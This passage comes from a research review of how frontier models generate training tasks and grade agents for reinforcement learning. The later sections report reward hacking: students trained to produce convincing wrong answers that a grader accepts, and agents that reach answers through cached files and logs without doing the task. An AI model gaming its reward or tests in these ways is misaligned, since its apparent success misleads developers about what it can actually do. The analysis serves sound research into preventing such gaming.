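At a success rate of 0.02 or 0.98, the student learns nothing from about 85 per cent of groups, because all eight rollouts get the same result. The developer still pays for all eight. Using 16 rollouts, as Wang and colleagues did, raises the chance of a mixed group only from 15 to 28 per cent and doubles the cost.

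Without information about the student, a generator will therefore write many tasks that are too hard or too easy. *Envs-FORGE* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) first measures the student's success rate, then uses it to decide what the generator writes. It starts from 100 seed tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands in a terminal. Each has an instruction, data files, a reference solution, tests and a container, which is an isolated copy of a computer system. The student attempts each seed, and its average reward is the estimate of $p$.

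For every seed there are six options. The generator can make the task harder, make it easier, or vary it at the same difficulty, and in each case it can either stay with the same skill or move to a neighbouring one. Wu and colleagues assume that a harder version lowers the success rate by 0.25 and an easier one raises it by 0.25, and they multiply these shifts by 0.65 if the skill changes. Each option then gets a score that depends on its predicted success rate $\tilde{p}$:

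$$F = \exp\left(-\frac{(\tilde{p} - 0.5)^2}{2 \times 0.2^2}\right)$$

The score is 1 when the predicted success rate is 0.5 and falls as the prediction moves away from 0.5 in either direction. In one example, the student solved a seed task 74.7 per cent of the time. A harder version that keeps the same skill has a predicted success rate of 0.497 and a score of almost 1. Another seed task was to install and monitor a live logging service, and the student never succeeded. The generator replaced it with a task about analysing fixed log files, which has a predicted success rate of 0.25 and a score of 0.46.

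Wu and colleagues choose with optimisation software that can also enforce quotas for particular skills. Without quotas, picking the highest of the six scores would give the same result. The 100 chosen options scored 49.9 in total, an average of about 0.5. A seed that the student always or never solves can score no more than 0.46, so most of the seeds were probably close to one of those extremes. If so, a single step of 0.25 was too small to bring them to the middle. The shifts are also assumptions, and the paper gives no success rates for the finished tasks.

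After the choice, a model rewrites all five parts of the task together. The task enters the training set only if its reference solution passes its tests. The pipeline does not run wrong solutions against the tests, so a task whose tests accept any solution would also enter the training set.

To measure the effect of the selection step, Wu and colleagues generated 100 accepted tasks with each of four methods. Three used a fixed instruction for every seed: write a close variant (few-shot), invent a related task (Self-Instruct), or make the task deeper or broader (Evol-Instruct). They trained a separate copy of Qwen 3.5 35B on each set by GRPO, with rewards from the tests alone. They then evaluated the trained models on two versions of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and on SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix 500 real faults in Python software.

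| Training tasks | Tokens used to write 100 tasks | tb-core | tb-2.0 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.0% | 23.0% | 73.4% |
| Few-shot | 2.44 million | 43.2% | 24.1% | 74.6% |
| Self-Instruct | 2.27 million | 45.6% | 27.3% | 75.2% |
| Evol-Instruct | 2.52 million | 46.8% | 25.6% | 75.8% |
| Envs-FORGE | 2.88 million | 49.2% | 29.4% | 77.1% |

(The prompt and completion tokens listed for Envs-FORGE add up to 2.48 million, 400,000 fewer than the stated total.) Smaller students also improved on tb-core, by 6.8 points for the 4B model, 7.2 for the 9B and 8.1 for the 27B.

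Most of the improvement came from training on 100 checked tasks, however they were chosen. Evol-Instruct alone accounts for 6.8 of the 9.2 points gained on tb-core, and choosing the difficulty adds the other 2.4. The 2.1-point lead over Self-Instruct on Terminal-Bench 2.0 amounts to about two of its 89 tasks, and Wu and colleagues report no error range. They also did not test their pipeline without the selection step.

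The experiment is still cleaner evidence about writing tasks than Agent World Model's, because no model graded the rollouts. It shows that a student can improve noticeably from 100 written tasks at about 23,000 to 29,000 tokens each. But Wu and colleagues do not name the model that wrote the tasks, so the result does not show whether a frontier model was needed.

### Tasks from software that already works

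Many pipelines start from real code, which provides a reference solution. If a generator breaks a working program, the original program is a correct answer. To show that the damage matters, the generator only needs to find a test that used to pass and now fails.

*SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) created tasks by introducing faults into 128 Python repositories. An agent installed each project and a person checked the installation. The pipeline then produced faults in several ways and kept those that made at least one existing test fail. A language model used the code change and a failing test to write a description like one a user might post. This produced 50,137 tasks for about $1,360 and 20 hours of one person's time, but that sum included descriptions for only 10,000 of the faults.

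Yang and colleagues compared the kinds of fault by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on equal numbers of recordings from each and testing it on SWE-bench Verified.

| How the fault arises | Cost per attempt | Attempts that break a test | Student's score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model deliberately inserts an error | 0.38 cents | 56.0% | 5.7% |
| A model rewrites a function from its description | 3.93 cents | 35.0% | 8.8% |
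| Fixed rules alter the code, for example by removing a condition | Nothing | 40.2% | 8.6% |
| A model undoes a past change to the project | 5.53 cents | 33.8% | 9.2% |

The scores are uncertain by about 1.5 to 1.8 points, so the lower three rows are effectively equal. Faults that a simple program generates at no cost trained the student as well as faults written by a language model. Asking a model directly for an error produced more usable faults than any other method, but they were the least useful for training.

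*CLI-Gym* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) creates tasks by breaking the system around the code. An agent starts in a container where everything works and receives instructions to make certain tests fail. In one case it overwrote a few bytes in two system libraries, so that the data-analysis package pandas no longer loaded and basic commands stopped working. A model then described the symptoms for whoever had to repair the system. Lin and colleagues obtained 1,655 tasks from 29 repositories and 4,066 instructions, using 2.3 billion tokens, or about 1.4 million per task. This is nearly 50 times what Envs-FORGE used per task, because the agent has to explore each system by trial and error.

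Scale-SWE makes tasks from faults that people have already fixed. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immersion in the GitHub Universe*, collected 6 million pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project, and had a language model filter them. Separate agents then built a working container, wrote tests and wrote the problem description for each task. The tests for the fault had to fail on the old code and pass after the real fix, and the other tests had to pass on both versions. This produced 100,000 tasks from 5,200 repositories. Open DeepSeek models built the containers and wrote the tests. The only closed model was Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the descriptions because it gave away less of the solution.

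All three groups trained their students by trajectory cloning. Yang and colleagues used 5,016 recordings of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to train a 32B Qwen model, which reached 40.2 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a gain of 33.4 points. Zhao, Chen and colleagues used about 71,000 recordings of DeepSeek-V3.2 and raised a 30B Qwen model from 22 to 64 per cent. Lin and colleagues used only 291 recordings, after training on 48,000 recordings of software repair, and raised a 32B Qwen model from 10.3 to 38.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 1.0. These gains come from both the tasks and the demonstrations, so we can't tell from them how much the same tasks would help in the hybrid route.

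### How generated tasks go wrong

Impossible tasks are the best-measured fault. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to review 100 of their environments. The models found bugs in 74 and 83 per cent of the environments respectively, and judged 14.0 and 11.5 per cent of the tasks impossible for any agent to complete. They judged 57.1 and 46.8 per cent of tasks impossible in EnvScaler, a competing set of 191 generated environments.

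The three student models each left 24 to 28 per cent of the tasks unsolved throughout training. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that their tasks are hard, but if the reviewers are right, about half of those unsolved tasks could be impossible.

An impossible task mostly wastes computation, but it can also distort training if the reward includes terms besides task success. If one of 16 failed attempts makes a malformed tool call and gets −1, the other 15 each get an advantage of about +0.26, so the student gets credit for failing without a malformed call.

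Tests that accept wrong solutions are harder to count. Requiring a test to fail on the broken code ensures that it rejects one wrong answer, but it may still accept half-finished repairs. The median Scale-SWE task has only two tests that detect the fault and 68 that check whether something else broke. Four doctoral students examined 100 of the tasks and found faults in the environment, tests or description of six. If that sample is representative, about 6,000 of the 100,000 tasks are faulty.

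An agent can also pass a sound test without doing the work. In Scale-SWE, a script deletes each project's later history so that an agent can't look up the real fix. Lin and colleagues threw out 126 of their 417 successful recordings because the agent took fewer than 20 steps or found the answer in cached files and installation logs. Under reinforcement learning, such shortcuts would have earned full reward and become more likely.

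Narrow variety is a subtler problem, because each task can be sound. Faults in SWE-smith are mostly logic errors, whereas real projects also have mismatched interfaces and inconsistent internal state. Zhao, Chen and colleagues trained the same model with the same procedure on their own tasks and on SWE-smith's, and it scored 64.0 per cent with theirs and 54.6 per cent with SWE-smith's. They attribute the difference to using real faults, but their set also covers 40 times as many repositories, which matters on its own. When Lin and colleagues kept the number of recordings at 100 but drew them from more and more projects, the score rose each time.

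Measures of variety can miss what all the tasks have in common. Wang and colleagues found no duplicated functions across their 1,000 environments, and tool names hardly overlapped. Yet every environment is a database behind a set of tools, and no task requires the agent to refuse. On the BFCLv3 questions that test whether a model avoids calling unsuitable functions, the 8B student's score fell from 76.4 to 70.8 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect the cause is their format reward, which always encourages tool use.

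Li and colleagues find that research has covered correctness much more thoroughly than variety, difficulty or realism. This matters for the hybrid route because correctness checks can only remove bad tasks, not add kinds of task that the generator didn't produce.

### Whether the generator has to be a frontier model

Wang and colleagues ran their pipeline with GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and the open model Qwen3.5-122B as generators. The environment code worked 86.8 per cent of the time with GPT-5, 99 per cent with Claude and 77 per cent with Qwen. On a five-point scale of task feasibility, GPT-5 scored 3.99, Claude 3.84 and Qwen 3.15. Every Qwen environment contained a bug, compared with 83 per cent of GPT-5's and 89 per cent of Claude's. Variety was about the same for all three.

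The closed models were clearly better at building whole environments. Some of the difference affects only the cost of generation, because a pipeline that discards code that doesn't run needs about 1.3 attempts per environment at a 77 per cent success rate and 1.01 at 99 per cent. Infeasible tasks are more serious, since Agent World Model has no check that removes them. Wang and colleagues did not train a student on Qwen's environments, so it is unknown how much the defects would have harmed the student's performance.

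The gap between closed and open models as task writers is smaller for software repair. In *SWE-at-Scale*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the same fault-writing instructions to GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the small open model Qwen3.5-9B, then measured how often other models could repair the results. When the instruction was to insert an error, GLM-5.3-Flash, which wrote none of the faults, repaired 59.1 per cent of GPT-5.4-mini's, 57.8 per cent of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's and 51.6 per cent of Qwen3.5-9B's. When it was to rewrite a function, the figures were 45.2, 47.4 and 48.4 per cent. On this measure the closed model had no advantage, though GPT-5.4-mini is a small model and not OpenAI's best.

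Chen and colleagues got harder tasks by training the 9B model to introduce faults into code. They reversed 13,407 real repairs from 688 repositories, so the model learned to turn correct code into the faulty code that people had once written. GLM-5.3-Flash solved 42.2 per cent of the resulting tasks. In a second version, the 9B model was trained on descriptions from DeepSeek-V4-Flash to describe the fault in words, and another model then wrote the code. GLM-5.3-Flash solved 35.3 per cent of those tasks. When Chen and colleagues used the direct version to generate 200 faults for each file, 88 per cent of the usable ones were still distinct.

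Harder tasks are not necessarily better for training, and Chen and colleagues did not train an agent on theirs. A weak student might almost never solve a task that strong models solve a third of the time, so $p(1-p)$ would be near zero and the task would teach it little. Still, the comparison weakens the case that a developer needs a closed frontier model to write repair tasks, as do SWE-smith's rule-made faults and Scale-SWE's mostly open pipeline. In all of these, existing code and its tests determine what counts as correct, and the generator adds mainly labour. A frontier model probably matters more where no working software exists to start from, as with an invented airline and its refund rules.

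### Using a published task set again

A generated task is a set of files, so others can train on a published one without calling the frontier model again. Yang and colleagues released SWE-smith's tasks, environments and tools, and Wang and colleagues released Agent World Model's pipeline and its 1,000 environments. Zhao, Chen and colleagues released the Scale-SWE data, and Lin and colleagues released the CLI-Gym environments. Wu and colleagues published the code for Envs-FORGE, which developers can run with a generator of their choice.

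SWE-smith's 50,137 tasks cost less than 3 cents each to make. A laboratory can download them without paying the company whose model wrote the bugs, opening an account with it or sending it requests. The release also includes recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which a developer who wants to avoid cloning would need to leave out.

Whether training needs further API calls depends on the reward. SWE-smith, Scale-SWE and CLI-Gym tasks come with tests that developers can run on their own machines. Agent World Model performed best with GPT-5 as grader, which cost up to $1.80 per training step, or about $170 for a full run of 96 steps. Wang and colleagues also supply a version that uses only test code, but it gave the weaker results in the table above.

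A published set also stays the same while the student improves. Envs-FORGE bases each batch on a particular student's success rates, so a stronger student may find most of the batch too easy. With a large collection such as SWE-smith, a developer can partly make up for this by letting the student try a sample of tasks several times, keeping those it solves about half the time, and repeating the selection as training goes on. This takes computation but doesn't need a frontier model.

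## Frontier models as graders

A test shows whether a repaired program works, and the developer can run it as often as needed. Much of an agent's work can't be tested this way. Code can confirm that the passenger's booking was cancelled, but not that the agent explained the rules correctly, and a medical answer or a research report doesn't change a database that code could check. Scoring 33,000 conversations by hand, at five minutes each, would take one person well over a year of full-time work. A grader model scores them instead, and Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of using Claude as one.

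Developers also use graders where a test exists. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes projects that combine rewards from tests with rewards from rubrics. In mathematics, for example, a rubric can penalise a faulty step that a check of the final answer would miss. One project used verifiable rewards for questions with a fixed answer and rubric rewards for open-ended ones, and combining them worked better than using either alone.

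### From human preferences to rubrics

Graders of this kind grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of responses, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the student trains on the reward model's scores. Because human comparisons are expensive, researchers began to use language models instead, an approach called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (Shen, Tu and Wang, 2026) traces this step to Anthropic's Constitutional AI of 2022 and to a 2024 comparison of human and AI feedback by Lee and other researchers. These methods still collected a fixed set of preferences before training a reward model on it.

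Reward models trained on preferences tend to pick up superficial features, such as a response's length or formatting, and they need many comparisons. Rubrics give the grader a more explicit standard. OpenAI's HealthBench, a test of medical advice, has 5,000 clinical conversations and about 48,000 criteria written by clinicians, and a language model checks responses against them. HealthBench was made to test finished models, but the same kind of checklist can supply a reward during training.

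### A rubric as the reward

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) at the data company Scale AI had OpenAI's GPT-4o or o3-mini write a separate rubric for each of about 20,000 medical questions and as many science questions. The model worked from a reference answer and wrote 7.5 criteria per question on average. For a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient whose blood is too acidic, an essential criterion is that the response recommends about 150 units in the first four hours, and an important one is that it explains why correcting the acidity fully at once would be risky.

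Let $w_j$ be the weight of criterion $j$, and let $c_j$ be 1 if response $\hat{y}$ to prompt $x$ meets it and 0 if not. The reward is the share of the total weight that the response earns:

$$r(x,\hat{y}) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x,\hat{y})}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Gunjal and colleagues set the weights at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. They word a pitfall positively, so that a response earns the weight by avoiding the mistake. A rubric for the refund could look like this, with the verdicts for the agent that cancelled at once, without asking for a reason or a yes:

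| Criterion | Category | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The booking is cancelled and refunded, and nothing else has changed | Essential | 1.0 | Yes |
| The agent lists the details and gets an explicit yes first | Essential | 1.0 | No |
| The agent asks why the passenger is cancelling | Important | 0.7 | No |
| The agent says when the refund will arrive | Optional | 0.3 | Yes |
| The agent promises nothing that the policy forbids | Pitfall | 0.9 | Yes |

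The rollout earns 1.0 + 0.3 + 0.9 = 2.2 out of 3.9, a reward of 0.56. A weighted sum therefore lets the agent offset a broken rule with points from other criteria. It also rewards inaction, since an agent that simply refuses the refund still earns 0.9/3.9 = 0.23 for promising nothing improper.

In a second version, the grader reads the whole rubric and gives one score from 1 to 10, which is scaled to between 0 and 1. This worked better than the weighted sum. The student was Qwen2.5-7B, trained with GRPO using 16 attempts per question and GPT-4o-mini as the grader. It did up to 31 per cent better on HealthBench and 7 per cent better on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, than a student graded from 1 to 10 without a rubric. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench test, so part of the larger gain may come from learning to write answers that this particular grader scores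 highly, a problem that doesn't affect the multiple-choice result.

A smaller experiment shows where the gain comes from. Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Copying expert answers, with no grader | 20.4% |
| Score from 1 to 10, nothing to compare with | 23.9% |
| Score from 1 to 10 against a reference answer | 31.7% |
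| Score with a model's rubric, made without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| Score with a model's rubric, made from the reference answer | 35.9% |
| Score with a human-written rubric | 34.8% |

Giving the grader either a reference answer or a rubric added about 8 points compared with a bare score, and a rubric made from the reference answer added 12. The finer details of the rubric mattered little. Removing its pitfalls changed nothing, and removing its category labels raised the score from 37.2 to 38.8 per cent. The choice of rubric writer made a modest difference. Without reference answers, rubrics written by GPT-4o led to a score of 34.2 per cent, and those written by the small open model Qwen-7B led to 31.9.

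### Other forms of verdict

The cheapest verdict is a yes or a no. On its own it gives GRPO little to work with, because every accepted attempt gets the same reward. Shen and colleagues get a finer score from the same question. They ask the grader whether a solution is correct and, instead of its answer, read the probabilities $p(\text{Yes})$ and $p(\text{No})$ that it assigns to the two words:

$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}, \qquad u = \frac{\log p(\text{Yes}) - \log p(\text{No})}{\tau}$$

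The constant $\tau$ controls how sharply the score separates good solutions from bad, and scores below a threshold become 0. With $\tau = 1$, the score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No", so probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 give a score of 0.8. The grader produces only one token, but the developer needs access to the token probabilities, which are always available for a model on the developer's own machine but may not be through a closed API.

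Shen and colleagues tested the forms of grading on 200 questions, each with one correct and one incorrect solution, and counted how often the correct solution scored higher. With the open model Qwen3-8B grading school mathematics, the yes/no probability scored the correct solution higher in 88.0 per cent of cases, a score from 1 to 10 against a reference answer in 86.5 per cent, and a score with a rubric in 74.5 per cent. The comparison puts rubrics at a disadvantage because GPT-5.6 wrote a single general rubric for the whole dataset. Ties also counted as errors, and whole-number scores tie more often than probabilities do.

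In pairwise grading, the grader reads two attempts and picks the better one. The four refund attempts make six pairs. Suppose the careful cancellation wins all three of its comparisons, the hasty one beats the refusal and the handover, and those two tie. Counting a tie as half a win, their shares of wins are 1, 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17, which can serve as rewards. The grader doesn't need a consistent scale, but the number of comparisons grows quickly, to 28 for eight attempts and 120 for sixteen. The ranking also doesn't show whether any attempt was good. If all four fail, the best failure still gets a positive advantage. This keeps the student learning on tasks that are too hard for it, but it may reinforce differences that don't matter.

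All these verdicts come after the rollout ends, so every token in it gets the same credit. A grader can instead rate each step, which is appealing for agents because one bad search early on can spoil a long rollout that is otherwise sound.

### Training a local grader on a larger model's verdicts

*SRR-Judge* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a grader for agents that answer hard questions by searching the web. At each step, the grader reads the history, the agent's reasoning and its next action, then rates the step from 1 to 5 for clarity, logic, the choice of search query and coverage of the question. It also writes an explanation and an improved version of the step.

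The ratings came from DeepSeek-V3.1. Running it at every step of every rollout would be too expensive, so Zhang and colleagues used it only to make training data. Four models attempted 6,050 questions, and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated each step five times, with the majority rating as the label. At about 4.4 steps per attempt, that makes roughly half a million ratings. Zhang and colleagues then dropped attempts whose average rating conflicted with whether the final answer was right, and trained the open model QwQ-32B on the rest. DeepSeek-V3.1 is also open, but the same steps would work with a closed model.

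The small grader performed about as well as the large one, DeepSeek-V3.1. Its average rating for an attempt correlated at 0.479 with the correctness of the final answer, higher than DeepSeek-V3.1's. The filter probably explains this, because it added information about correct answers that the large model's verdicts lacked. When each grader corrected QwQ-32B's steps as the agent worked, the agent solved 9.1 per cent of BrowseComp, a test of hard web research, with the small grader and 11.3 per cent with DeepSeek-V3.1. On the Chinese version, it solved 29.2 and 29.1 per cent respectively.

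To produce training data, the agent proposed five versions of each step, and the grader chose the best one and rewrote it if its rating was below 4. Zhang and colleagues kept the attempts that reached a correct answer and trained the agent on them with the ordinary cloning loss, because online reinforcement learning on the live web would have cost too much. They also trained one control agent on attempts selected only by their final answers.

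| Agent | BrowseComp | BrowseComp (Chinese) | Xbench-DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, untrained | 5.4% | 23.4% | 46.0% |
| After cloning DeepSeek-V3.1's recordings | 12.6% | 31.8% | 52.7% |
| Then one round selected by final answer only | 13.9% | 32.8% | 56.5% |
| Then one round with the step-by-step grader | 15.1% | 36.5% | 59.7% |
| Then a second round with the grader | 16.2% | 38.3% | 61.3% |

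The grader added 1.2 to 3.7 points over selection by final answer, and the smallest of these gains is within the variation between runs. Cloning supplied 7.4 of the 13.7 points of average improvement from the first row to the last. The rounds with the grader also include some copying, because the agent trained on steps that the grader rewrote.

When the local grader corrected DeepSeek-V3.1, a much stronger agent than the one it was built for, performance fell on all three tests, including a drop from 20.7 to 17.0 per cent on BrowseComp. A student that improves a great deal may therefore become too strong for its grader, and the developer would have to go back to a stronger model for new verdicts.

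### How much of the grader's knowledge reaches the student

Developers who pay for a frontier grader hope that training will transfer some of its knowledge to the student model. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) tested this in 814 training runs. The students, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, answered short factual questions from memory or said "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering earned more on average only if the grader accepted more than half of the answers. Each run took 120 GRPO steps on 750 questions, followed by a test on about 750 new ones.

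The graders included an answer key, five open models of 8 to 13 billion parameters, and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which is far stronger than either student. The open models returned a probability that the answer was correct. At a threshold of 0.5, the Qwen grader accepted 70 to 80 per cent of the untrained students' answers, many of them wrong, and the students trained with it learned to answer everything. Yue and Vance therefore also ran stricter versions, the strictest of which accepted only 35 per cent.

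To measure what the students had learned from their graders, each was compared with a simple rule for the untrained model. The untrained model answers each new question 32 times and abstains on the questions where its answers agree least, at the same rate as the trained student. On a scale where a right answer earns 100 and "I don't know" earns 50, students trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below this rule. Students graded by Sonnet scored 0.3 points above it, which is too little to distinguish from zero.

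Yue and Vance also tracked individual questions. With Sonnet as the grader, 2.0 answers in a hundred changed from wrong to right and 1.5 from right to wrong. Training itself causes some of these changes, so they subtracted the changes in students whose grader had no knowledge beyond the student's own. The remaining net gain per hundred new questions was 0.8 correct answers with Sonnet, 0.4 with the answer key and 1.2 with a grader that was given the reference answer.

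Their explanation is that a reward can only reinforce answers the student already gives, and that the student must answer new questions without the grader. If the student names the right capital once in a hundred tries, a group of eight attempts has about an 8 per cent chance of including it. If the student never names it, no grader can reward that answer. Learning the capital of one country through training also doesn't help with the capital of another. On a new question, the student can use only its own confidence and anything it has learned about that kind of question.

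Llama did apply what it learned about one kind of question to new questions of that kind, even when the grader was wrong. The 750 training questions included 17 about the capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia. Llama answered twelve correctly, but the strict Qwen grader rejected eleven of those answers. The grader gave "Rome" a probability of 0.96 as the capital of the Roman Republic, but its strict setting accepted only answers above 0.98. After training, Llama refused to name 98 per cent of the 187 former-state capitals it had known, none of which had appeared in training. It still named the capitals of present-day states.

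To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance copied the Qwen grader's verdicts at a milder setting, where it accepts as many answers as the answer key does, and changed only the twelve by hand. With all twelve accepted, Llama refused 5 per cent of the unseen former-state capitals. With all twelve rejected, it refused 90 per cent. The knowledge was still there, because the strict graders' Llama students gave the right capital 95 per cent of the time when Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know". A majority vote of five graders didn't prevent the loss either, since they shared the same doubt. (If a few unfounded rejections can do this by accident, a provider might do it on purpose by altering its verdicts.)

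The table shows results for questions from PopQA, one of the three question sets. The student's own vote is the grader without outside knowledge. It uses the 32 answers the student gives to each question before training. If at least 20 agree, the answer they share becomes the key. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earns a reward.

| Grader | Score, Qwen student | Score, Llama student | Known former-state capitals refused (Qwen / Llama) |
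|---|---|---|---|
| None, untrained student | 65.3 | 80.7 | – |
| Answer key | 71.4 | 83.7 | 0% / 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.8 | 84.2 | 0% / 0% |
| The student's own vote | 71.2 | 82.9 | 9% / 11% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, threshold 0.5 | 65.5 | 81.7 | 0% / 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, strictest version | 66.9 | 69.0 | 82% / 98% |

On average across the three question sets, students graded by their own vote scored within 0.2 points of those graded by the answer key. Students graded by Sonnet scored 2.0 points higher than those graded by their own vote. Yue and Vance conclude that developers may not need a grader to teach a model when to abstain.

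The experiment is a hard case for transfer, though. The questions ask for single facts, and the students had no tools for finding facts they lacked. An agent at the refund desk can look up the insurance. It needs to learn to do so, to ask for the reason and to get confirmation, and these habits are the same for every passenger. They resemble the lessons that did carry over. For example, Yue and Vance found that a grader that preferred long answers made its student write longer answers to new questions in all eight runs, and that a third of one student's previously wrong answers were then right. Their students were also small, and a penalty kept them close to the untrained model. The experiment therefore shows that grading is a poor way to teach facts, but not how well a strong grader can teach an agent to act.

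### Whether a stronger grader makes a stronger student

Agent World Model shows the clearest gain for tool-using agents, but its experiment compared GPT-5's verdicts with often faulty tests rather than with a weaker grader.

Gunjal and colleagues did vary the grader, using GPT-4o-mini and open Qwen models of three sizes. These are the scores of the trained students on medical questions:

| Grader in training | With a rubric | Without a rubric |
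|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.9% | 25.3% |
| Qwen, 32B | 26.2% | 25.4% |
| Qwen, 14B | 25.0% | 24.9% |
| Qwen, 7B | 26.7% | 22.0% |

Without a rubric, replacing GPT-4o-mini with the smallest grader lowers the score by 3.3 points. With a rubric, the drop is 1.2 points, and the smallest grader does better than the two larger Qwen models. A rubric seems to make up for much of the gap between a weak grader and a strong one. However, GPT-4o-mini is not a frontier model, and the comparison has no error range.

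Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, went further and let the student grade itself. Their grader is a frozen copy of the student from before training, which answers true or false for each rubric criterion. They also divide the reward among the tokens of the response. Let $\mathbf{e}_t$ be the list of numbers that represents token $t$ inside the grader, and let $\mathbf{g}_t$ be the direction in which changing those numbers would most increase the probability of the grader's verdict $z$. Each token's share of the reward $r$ is then

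$$b_t = \mathbf{g}_t^{\top}\mathbf{e}_t, \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{b_t/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{b_k/\tau}}, \qquad r_t = \alpha_t\, r$$

A token that contributed more to the verdict gets a larger share. The calculation needs access to the inside of the grader, so a developer can't do it with a model behind an API. On HealthBench, a Qwen student with 1.5 billion parameters rose from 32.2 to 44.5, compared with 39.5 for ordinary GRPO. Larger graders barely improved on the frozen copy:

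| Test | Graded by the frozen copy, 1.5B | Graded by Qwen2.5-7B | Graded by Llama-3.1-8B | Graded by Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 44.5 | 45.3 | 43.7 | 45.9 |
| RaR-Medicine | 35.5 | 36.6 | 34.5 | 36.3 |
| ResearchQA | 55.0 | 55.6 | 56.8 | 55.4 |
| RaR-Science | 43.3 | 43.1 | 43.6 | 43.5 |

The largest grader leads by 1.4 points on HealthBench, and this may overstate its advantage because Qwen3-30B also graded the test. The student still relied on outside knowledge, since doctors wrote HealthBench's criteria, and GPT-4o and o3-mini wrote those for the two RaR sets from Gunjal and colleagues. A frontier model may therefore contribute more by writing rubrics than by applying them. Writing them takes one request per question, before training starts, while grading takes one for every attempt. The graders judged written answers to questions, and an agent's long rollout with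 many tool calls may be harder for a small model to judge.

### How a student learns to exploit its grader

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what the reward is supposed to measure. A grader that accepts some wrong answers makes this possible. GRPO reinforces those wrong answers along with the right ones, and they become more common if they are easier for the student to produce.

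Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured this on school mathematics with the open model Qwen3-4B. The model answered questions, judged its own answers without a reference, and was trained to prefer the ones it accepted. Zhou had it answer without working through the problem, which kept its accuracy low, and checked the results against true answers that the grader never saw. The grader's acceptance rate rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while accuracy stayed at about 20 per cent. The wrong answers were tidy solutions with an arithmetic mistake, and they had not become longer or begun to use formatting tricks.

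Let $a$ be the share of answers that are right, $t$ the probability that the grader accepts a right answer, and $f$ the probability that it accepts a wrong one. The acceptance rate is $p = at + (1-a)f$, so it exceeds the true accuracy by

$$p - a = (1-a)f - a(1-t) \le 1-a$$

Training pushes $f$ towards 1, and the gap can grow as large as the share of wrong answers. With 20 per cent of answers right, it could reach about 0.8, and Zhou measured 0.735. When the same model reasoned step by step and got 84 per cent right, the gap was 0.086. This creates a conflict for the developer, because GRPO learns most from tasks that the student solves about half the time, and half of the attempts at those tasks are wrong and open to exploitation.

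Three obvious remedies failed. A larger, 14-billion-parameter grader from the same family accepted 57 per cent of the student's wrong answers before training and 77 per cent after it, although the student had never trained against that grader. When graders from three families had to agree, they still accepted 55 per cent. A grader told to recompute the solution before judging it still accepted 72 per cent, because it could see the student's answer and tended to arrive at the same result.

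Making the grader commit to its own answer before comparing it with the student's cut the share of wrong answers it accepted from 72 to 1.2 per cent. When Zhou used this method for the training reward, the grader kept rejecting wrong answers throughout training. A grader that works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself, so its error rate can't exceed the share of problems it gets wrong. Frontier models have an advantage here because they can solve more of the problems.

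Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found that stronger graders limit the damage without removing it. He trained small Qwen students by GRPO on school mathematics with various frozen graders, and trained others on the true answers for comparison. These are the results for the student with 1.5 billion parameters, which started at 61 per cent accuracy:

| Grader | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted late in training | Student's accuracy after 150 steps |
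|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56% | 98% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36% | 78% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22% | 54% | 61% |
| True answers | – | – | 65% |

The weakest grader made the student much worse, and the strongest left it where it started. Only grading against the true answers produced a clear gain, 5.4 points on a larger test. Across all twelve pairings of student and grader, no average gain exceeded 4 points. A grader's size alone was also an unreliable sign of its quality. With an even smaller student, graders of 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families accepted 47, 76 and 89 per cent of wrong answers late in training. Wang's graders were all far weaker than a frontier model, so his results don't show whether a frontier model would bring a gain or merely avoid harm.

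Combining verdicts with verifiable rewards is another protection. Shen and colleagues trained a 350-million-parameter student on a grader's verdicts alone, and its accuracy collapsed on SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, even though its reward stayed high. When they added questions with known answers, it reached 41.8 per cent, slightly above the 41.4 per cent it got from known answers alone. On the 2024 competition mathematics exam, a 600-million-parameter student scored 10.7 per cent when trained on known answers, 15.5 per cent when trained on verdicts for a larger set of questions, and 16.7 per cent when trained on both.

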